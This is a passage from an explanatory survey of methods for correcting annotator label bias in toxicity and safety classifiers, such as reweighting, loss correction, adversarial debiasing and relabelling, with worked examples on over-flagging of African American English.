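Another approach is to use outside knowledge about the errors. In a Bayesian model, researchers express their beliefs about an unknown quantity as a prior, a range of more and less likely values, and then update it with data. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, tested this on diabetes, using a national health survey that records blood sugar as well as diagnoses so they could check the answers.

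Mikhaeil and colleagues trained the model on diagnoses, which miss some diabetics. In the model, patients are diagnosed only when their illness is severe enough, and uninsured patients have to be sicker than insured ones to be diagnosed. How much sicker can't be estimated from diagnoses alone, so the researchers relied on published estimates that 29% of uninsured diabetics and 16% of insured ones are undiagnosed. The model's predictions closely matched those of a model trained on the true outcomes.

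Outside estimates like these rarely exist for safety labels. Mikhaeil and colleagues varied the assumptions in simulated arrest data and found that a wrong belief about how policing relates to crime made the estimates biased again. A wrong assumption about annotators would also bias the estimate for Group 2. If researchers know that annotators catch 70% of the harm, but only that the false-flag rate is between 10% and 20%, the harm rate could be anywhere from 17.5% down to 1%.

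Hierarchical models can also estimate many groups together, using data from the other groups to inform the estimates for a group with few checked messages. This makes estimates from small samples less erratic, but it partly pools the groups by pulling each one's error rates towards the average. If this moved Group 2's estimated false-flag rate from 15% to 12.5%, its estimated harm rate would rise from 10% to about 14%.

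Guerdan and colleagues describe a way to estimate the error rates from the labels, using "anchor" assumptions. For safety labels, this would mean training a model to predict the chance that annotators flag each message. If some messages are certainly harmless, the lowest predicted chance is the false-flag rate, and if some are certainly harmful, the highest is the detection rate. This works only if annotators are equally likely to flag every harmless message. But they might never flag "good morning" and usually flag a friendly phrase that they misunderstand. The lowest chance would then be zero, and the method would estimate a false-flag rate of zero despite those mistakes.

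When nobody can defend a particular error rate, researchers can calculate bounds like those in the earlier COMPAS analysis. Fawkes and colleagues do this with causal sensitivity analysis. An auditor draws a diagram of what might influence the true outcome, the label and the prediction, then sets a limit on the share of labels that could be wrong. Software finds the highest and lowest values of a fairness measure that fit the data and the diagram within that limit. Repeating this with different limits shows at what limit the result stops being informative.

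The flagged shares of the two groups differ by 7 percentage points. If up to 3.5% of the labels in each group could be wrong, both groups could have a harm rate of 17%, so the data would no longer show that harm differs between them. The real rate is 10% in both groups, but the analysis would have to allow for more errors to include it. The analysis can therefore show that a conclusion is fragile without finding the true rate.

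Stronger assumptions give narrower bounds. When Fawkes and colleagues repeated the COMPAS analysis, they tried assuming that, among people in the same group with the same true behaviour, other characteristics don't affect whether the label is wrong. This narrowed the bounds considerably and reduced the range for the false-negative rate to a single value. For text, the corresponding assumption would be that wording doesn't affect annotators' mistakes, which is false for dialect, reclaimed slurs and coded threats.

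## Which corrections work when a model must be trained on biased labels?

Developers can sometimes avoid biased labels by choosing different annotators or by rewriting the policy given to a guard model. Otherwise they have to train on the labels they have and try to compensate for the errors. Some methods provably recover the right classifier, but only under an assumption about how the labels went wrong, usually that the bias works the same way on every message from a group. This is seldom true of text, because annotators' mistakes depend on the words. The methods have achieved much less on toxicity data than the proofs suggest.

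### Reweighting the examples

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, imagine a labeller who tries to be accurate but is biased against certain groups. They suppose that the true labels satisfy a fairness condition such as demographic parity, which here means that harm is equally common in every group. The biased labels break that condition by some amount but otherwise stay as close to the true labels as possible. (The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare probability distributions.) For demographic parity, it follows that

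odds of a "harmful" label = *b*_g × true odds of harm,

where the odds are the chance of harm divided by the chance of no harm, and *b*_g is a single number for each group *g*. If *b* is 2 for some group, a message from that group with an even chance of being harmful gets a "harmful" label two times out of three.

Weights can cancel this factor by making a group's "harmful" examples count for less during training and its "harmless" ones for more. Nobody knows *b*_g, so the algorithm searches for the right weights:

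1. Train a classifier with equal weights.
2. Compare the share of each group's messages that it flags with the share it flags overall.
3. If it flags a group too often, lower the weight of that group's "harmful" examples and raise the weight of its "harmless" ones. If it flags a group too seldom, do the opposite.
4. Retrain with the new weights and go back to step 2.

Jiang and Nachum prove that, with the right weights *w*, every message *x* satisfies

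*w*(*x*, *y*) P(*Y* = *y* | *x*) = φ(*x*) P(*Y*∗ = *y* | *x*).

The weighted labels are then in the same proportion as the true ones, so training on them is equivalent to training on the true labels. The factor φ(*x*) is the same for both labels, so it changes only how much each message counts.

In the earlier two-group example, 10% of each group's messages are harmful, but annotators flag 13.5% of Group 1's and 20.5% of Group 2's. If a model's only input is the writer's group, the algorithm would bring both predictions to about 16.7%. This treats the groups equally, but the prediction is still far above 10%, because comparing the groups can't reveal mistakes that annotators make about both.

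The assumption about odds also excludes the mistakes that matter most for dialect. A message that is certainly harmless has true odds of zero, and multiplying zero by *b* still gives zero, so the assumption implies that annotators never flag such a message. In practice, annotators do flag harmless phrases they misunderstand. If every example of such a phrase is labeled "harmful", no weighting can help, because there is no example labeled "harmless" to give more weight.

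Jiang and Nachum tested the method on five standard datasets under four fairness conditions. In 15 of the 20 comparisons, it came closer to satisfying the condition than ordinary training and the rival corrections did. But they measured accuracy against the recorded labels, so these tests can't show whether the method recovered the true ones. On data about crime in American communities, the error rate rose from 11.6% to 30.1% under demographic parity, but nobody can tell how many of the new "errors" were correct predictions that the recorded labels counted as wrong.

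Another of their tests did have true labels. They took images of handwritten digits and changed the labels of a random 20% of the training images to "2". Ordinary training classified 88.2% of the test digits correctly, compared with 96.2% for reweighting and 97.9% for training on the true labels. However, the researchers had given the algorithm the information that a tenth of the digits should be 2s. Doing the same for a safety filter would require knowing the true rate of harm.

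### Equal opportunity and equalized odds

In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) ask whether a fairness constraint can make a classifier more accurate. In their model of labelling bias, annotators label Group A correctly, but each positive example in Group B has the same chance of being mislabelled as negative. They had in mind positives such as good job applicants, but the model also applies to over-flagging if "allowed" is the positive label. Annotators then flag some of Group B's harmless messages at random and never miss harmful ones.

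Equal opportunity and equalized odds behave very differently when a filter is trained on biased labels. Equal opportunity requires the filter to pass the same share of each group's messages labelled "allowed". Equalized odds requires this and also requires the filter to pass the same share of each group's messages labelled "harmful". Developers have to check both constraints against the biased labels because nobody has the true ones.

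Suppose each group posts 900 harmless messages and 100 harmful ones, and annotators wrongly flag 60% of Group B's harmless messages. A perfect filter would score as follows:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled "allowed" | 900 | 360 |
| Share of these that the filter passes | 100% | 100% |
| Messages labelled "harmful" | 100 | 640 |
| Share of these that the filter passes | 0% | 84% |

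The perfect filter satisfies equal opportunity because the annotators label some harmless messages "harmful" but never label a harmful message "allowed". It violates equalized odds because it passes 540 harmless messages that the annotators labeled "harmful". A developer who required equalized odds would therefore rule out the perfect filter.

Equal opportunity also stops the model from learning a bad filter. Without this constraint, the model would learn to flag everything from Group B, because that contradicts only 360 labels, while the perfect filter contradicts 540. Under equal opportunity, a filter that flags everything from Group B must also flag everything from Group A. This contradicts another 900 labels, for a total of 1,260, so the perfect filter now contradicts fewer labels.

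Blum and Stangl prove the general result. Let *r* be Group B's share of the data, η the error rate of the best possible classifier, and ν the chance that annotators mislabel a positive example in Group B. Equal opportunity recovers the best classifier if

(1 − *r*)(1 − 2η) + *r*[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0.

This holds for any ν below 1 if Group B makes up at most a third of the data and the best classifier is wrong less than a quarter of the time.

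The constraint helps only in a narrow range of cases, where most of the labels on Group B's harmless messages are wrong. If annotators had wrongly flagged 40% of those messages at random, ordinary training would have found the perfect filter without the constraint, because most of the labels would still be right. Annotators may have mislabeled most of the harmless AAE examples in the 2017 tweets, since they called nearly all the AAE examples offensive.

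The labeling mistakes must also be random. Suppose annotators flag every harmless message that contains a certain friendly phrase. A model that copies their labels passes every message labeled "allowed" and none labeled "harmful" in both groups, so it satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds on those labels while repeating every mistake.

Harm that annotators miss also causes problems. In the earlier example, they left 10 harmful messages unflagged in Group 1 and 30 in Group 2. A perfect filter would block those messages, so it would pass 98.8% of the messages labeled "allowed" in Group 1 and 96.2% in Group 2. Because these rates differ, even equal opportunity, strictly enforced, would exclude the perfect filter.

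Blum and Stangl also study a simpler reweighting method that gives Group B's positive examples (here, unflagged messages) more weight until the ratio of positives to negatives matches Group A's. This works for labelling bias alone, but it can fail if the dataset also leaves out some of Group B's messages. Suppose annotators wrongly flag 45 of the group's 900 harmless messages, and the dataset includes only 50 of its 100 harmful ones, all flagged. Then 95 of the 950 messages collected, or 10%, are flagged. This is the same rate as in a correctly labelled group, so the method changes nothing, although almost half the flags are wrong.

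### What if harm isn't equally common?

Reweighting for demographic parity requires harm to be equally common in every group, which Blum and Stangl's proof also assumes. They accept that this assumption won't be realistic everywhere, but point out that police arrest some groups far more often for offences that all groups commit at similar rates.

For dialects, the assumption could apply to everything people write or only to the messages in a dataset. It is plausible for everything people write, since nothing in AAE's grammar makes its speakers more abusive. These methods depend on it holding within the dataset, which is much less certain because searching for slurs and swear words can fill a dataset with unusually offensive AAE tweets.

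Suppose annotators make no mistakes, and 10% of the messages collected from Group 1 and 20% of those from Group 2 are harmful. If a model knows only the group, reweighting would move its estimates for both groups to about 14%. A filter adjusted this way would tend to flag harmless messages from Group 1 and miss harmful ones from Group 2. If most abuse by Group 2's members targets other members, a correction meant to protect the group would expose it to more abuse.

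Equal opportunity depends less on this assumption. A perfect filter satisfies it by passing every harmless message from both groups, even if their harm rates differ. But when even the best filter makes mistakes, different harm rates can cause it to pass a larger share of one group's harmless messages than of the other's, and strictly requiring equal opportunity would then rule it out.

### Correcting the loss

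Training a model means minimising its loss, a number that measures how bad its predictions are. If a developer knows how often annotators err, perhaps from a checked sample, the developer can adjust the loss instead of assuming equal harm. For any message, let *L*₁ be the loss if the message is harmful and *L*₀ the loss if it is harmless. With the miss rate *m* and false-flag rate *f* for the writer's group, the corrected loss is

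[(1 − *f*)*L*₁ − *mL*₀] / (1 − *m* − *f*) for a flagged message, and

[(1 − *m*)*L*₀ − *fL*₁] / (1 − *m* − *f*) for an unflagged one.

On average, this equals the loss on the true labels. In Group 2, where *m* is 30% and *f* is 15%, each flagged message counts as 1.55 harmful messages minus 0.55 harmless ones, and each unflagged message counts as 1.27 harmless messages minus 0.27 harmful ones. Over 205 flagged and 795 unflagged messages, these weights add up to the true counts of 100 harmful and 900 harmless messages. Using the two groups' average error rates instead would create a false gap in harm, as it did when correcting the flagged shares.

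Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, apply corrections of this kind with separate error rates for each group. They correct the fairness constraint as well as the loss, and one of their examples shows why this is necessary. Annotators label Group A perfectly but get a quarter of Group B's labels wrong, in both directions, and one classifier has to serve both groups. Ordinary training would find all of Group A's actual positives and two-thirds of Group B's. If the classifier is forced to find the same share of *labelled* positives in each group, it finds 50% in each and looks fair. But it now finds only half of Group A's actual positives and still two-thirds of Group B's, so the constraint has hurt Group A without helping Group B.

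This shows how much the benefit of a constraint depends on the type of error. It doesn't contradict Blum and Stangl, who assume that annotators err in only one direction and that the classifier can use a different rule for each group.

The corrected loss fixes the totals but doesn't identify which flags are wrong. If all 135 of Group 2's wrong flags fell on one friendly phrase, every example of the phrase would count as 1.55 harmful messages minus 0.55 harmless ones. The model would learn to flag the phrase with more confidence than it would without the correction.

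*An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels* (Nanda, Gowal and Uesato, 2021) tested loss correction and several simpler methods on about 925,000 online comments. Five per cent of the comments kept their human labels. Neural networks that imperfectly imitated human annotators labelled the rest, and their labels were more biased about identity groups than the human ones. The paper's loss correction used the same error rates for all groups, estimated from the human-labelled comments.

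Final training on the human-labelled comments brought every method to an AUC of about 0.949, compared with about 0.942 for a model trained only on those comments. The bias hardly changed. When only one of two harmless comments mentioned an identity group, every model scored that comment as more toxic about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased model. The model trained only on human labels was the least biased on this measure, by a tiny margin. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the human labels were probably biased too, which may have contributed to the 68%.

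### Adversarial training

*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* tried to stop a classifier from using dialect at all. The system has an encoder, which turns a tweet into a list of numbers, and a classifier, which uses those numbers to predict toxicity. After ordinary training, the researchers added an adversary, a second classifier that tries to guess from the same numbers whether the tweet is in AAE. They then alternated between training the adversary to guess better and training the other two parts to minimise

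α × (toxicity loss) + (1 − α) × (loss for letting the adversary do better than a coin flip).

They set α to 0.05, which puts most of the emphasis on hiding the dialect.

For the classifier trained on the 2018 tweets, the share of non-abusive AAE tweets labelled abusive fell from 20.9% to 17.7%, and overall accuracy fell from 81.2% to 80.3%. For the classifier trained on the 2017 tweets, the rate of false "offensive" labels on AAE tweets rose from 38.3% to 42.6%. This rise means little because annotators had labelled 97% of the AAE test tweets toxic, leaving only 49 that could be false positives. In a separate sample of tweets associated with African American users, all presumed harmless, the false positive rate fell from 16.4% to 14.3% for the 2018 classifier and barely changed for the 2017 one.

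The adversary's accuracy dropped by no more than about 10 percentage points, so the encoder's output still contained a good deal of information about dialect. When *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* pushed the training further, the toxicity classifier's accuracy fell sharply. Removing all information about dialect would have carried a different risk, because the classifier would then have to flag AAE and other tweets at the same rate, which is right only if harm is equally common in both.

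### Relabelling by translation

Zhou and colleagues compared changing the labels with several ways of removing bias during training. In one, they trained a small model to predict toxicity from dialect alone, then trained the main model alongside it so that the main model would learn whatever dialect couldn't explain. In another, they kept only the one-third of training tweets that were hardest for a model to learn, on the theory that easy examples contain misleading shortcuts.

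The researchers changed the labels of the 954 "toxic" AAE tweets whose translations into standard English looked harmless to "non-toxic". This assumes that a tweet and its translation deserve the same label, that GPT-3 translated the tweets faithfully, and that the classifier labels standard English correctly.

| Training method | False positives on AAE tweets | F1 | Flagged, African American authors | Flagged, white authors |
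|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 16.8% | 92.3 | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| Dialect-only model alongside | 16.1% | 92.3 | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Hardest third of the tweets | 13.7% | 92.6 | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Relabelling by translation | 12.7% | 91.6 | 10.6% | 6.9% |

Relabelling cut false positives on African American English by about a quarter and lowered F1 by 0.7 points. The real drop in F1 may have been smaller, or even zero, because Zhou and colleagues had to calculate it from the original labels, so a model that rightly passed a mislabelled tweet was marked wrong. The same problem affects the false-positive rates, which cover only tweets that annotators had labelled non-toxic.

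The tweet writers' self-reported race allows a check that doesn't use those labels. Relabelling reduced the ratio between the two groups' flagging rates from 1.74 to 1.53. Training on the hardest tweets, which did best on false positives among the other methods, raised it to 1.84. This is the best evidence from these early trials that correcting labels works better than adjusting the training to compensate for them, though relabelling left most of the gap.

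Zhou and colleagues present the method as a demonstration and strongly advise against using it in practice, partly because GPT-3 had probably seen little AAE and could add toxic language of its own. Better translators might solve those problems, but this kind of relabelling only removes "toxic" labels, so it can't find harm that annotators missed. It also can't help with a reclaimed slur if the translation keeps the slur.

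### Retraining an image-prompt filter

In the 2026 study of filters for image generators, Kim and colleagues also tried to remove the bias they had found. They retrained a filter of the same type as NSFW-T on their own prompts, varying the share in standard American English while keeping the training set the same size. They kept each original prompt and its five dialect translations together in either the training or the test data, and repeated every run with ten random seeds.

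The researchers compared three ways of training. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on randomly chosen batches of prompts. Balanced sampling uses the same prompts but draws equally from 12 groups, one for each combination of six varieties of English and two labels. GroupDRO also draws equally from these groups, but it minimises the loss on the worst-performing group.

| Standard English in training data | Training method | Accuracy in worst group | Average gap in false positives |
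|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Ordinary | 68.2% | 11.5 points |
| 99.5% | Ordinary | 84.6% | 5.2 points |
| 99.5% | Balanced sampling | 90.8% | 3.0 points |
| 99.5% | GroupDRO | 91.5% | 2.9 points |
| 99% | Ordinary | 99.5% | 0.1 points |
| 17% (equal shares) | Ordinary | 99.95% | 0.0 points |

Kim and colleagues conclude that balanced exposure to the dialects explains most of the gain and that GroupDRO's objective adds little. The averages support this, but the results varied so much between seeds (a standard deviation of 5.6 to 6.8 points in the gap at 99.5%) that even the benefit of balanced sampling is uncertain. The effect of adding dialect data is much clearer, since about 40 dialect prompts in a training set of roughly 4,150 were enough to remove nearly all the gap.

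The result is encouraging, but the experiment addressed a shortage of dialect examples, not biased labels. Each dialect prompt inherited the label of the standard English prompt it came from, and the researchers presumed those labels were correct. If annotators had labelled the dialect prompts directly and flagged too many harmless ones, balanced exposure could have taught the filter their mistakes more thoroughly.

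The task may also have been unusually easy. GPT-5.4 had added camera terms such as "35mm lens" to the harmless prompts but not to the harmful ones. A filter could score well by recognising those terms, which would help explain why so few dialect examples were enough. Kim and colleagues attribute the high accuracy to real differences between safe and unsafe content, but they didn't test the filter on harmless prompts written in the style of the harmful ones.

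Inheriting labels is still useful when the original labels are trustworthy. A harmless request keeps its harmless label when translated into any dialect, so annotators don't need to understand every dialect. But the translations also inherit any mistake in the original label, and the method can't supply phrases that have no standard English equivalent.

### Finding the wrong labels automatically

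Label-correction methods try to find and change wrong labels without a trusted sample. *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness* (Oliveira e Silva, Soares and colleagues, 2023) compared six of them on standard datasets about subjects such as bank marketing and phishing websites. The researchers flipped labels at random, at rates that differed between groups, and tested how well each method corrected these errors. A hybrid method offered the best balance of accuracy and fairness. It clusters similar examples, trains two very different models on those whose labels match their cluster's, and uses the models to reconsider the rest. A method that only clusters examples reduced discrimination most but lost more accuracy.

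Methods that correct a label by comparing it with the labels of similar examples rely on most of those labels being correct. This is usually true when errors are random, so a wrong label stands out. But if annotators wrongly flag nine out of ten uses of a friendly phrase, the one correct label stands out instead, and the method may change it to match the others.

A newer method, Sulaiman and Roy's *GFLC* (2025), links each example to its nearest neighbours and corrects labels using those links and a model's confidence. It also favours corrections that bring the groups' rates of positive labels closer together. This could counteract a consistent bias against one group, but it relies again on the assumption that harm is equally common in every group. The largest improvements came at high rates of label noise.

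*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to real annotation bias. The task is to outline an object, such as a mole in a medical photograph. In some of the datasets, some annotators drew tight outlines and others drew loose ones. In most of the tests, though, the researchers decided which group of images got which style. They left the labels in another dataset unchanged, but it had no second set of outlines for comparison, so they couldn't tell whether a difference between skin tones came from bad labels.

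In their method, the model learns a separate labelling style for each group during training, and the method partly ignores the outlines drawn for the group with the suspect labels. The trained model then applies the style from the group with more reliable labels to every image. This reduced disparities when the researchers had correctly identified that group. A similar text filter would score every message as if annotators had treated it like standard English, but nobody has shown that this works when dialect is in the words themselves.

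None of this work tests whether a method can find real annotators' mistakes about harmful text. When nobody knows which group has the better labels, Parikh and colleagues' method can choose the group whose labels the model learns most easily, but they warn that labels may be easy to learn for reasons unrelated to their quality. The one-sided labels on AAE in the 2017 tweets would be very easy to learn, so the method might wrongly choose them as the reliable ones.
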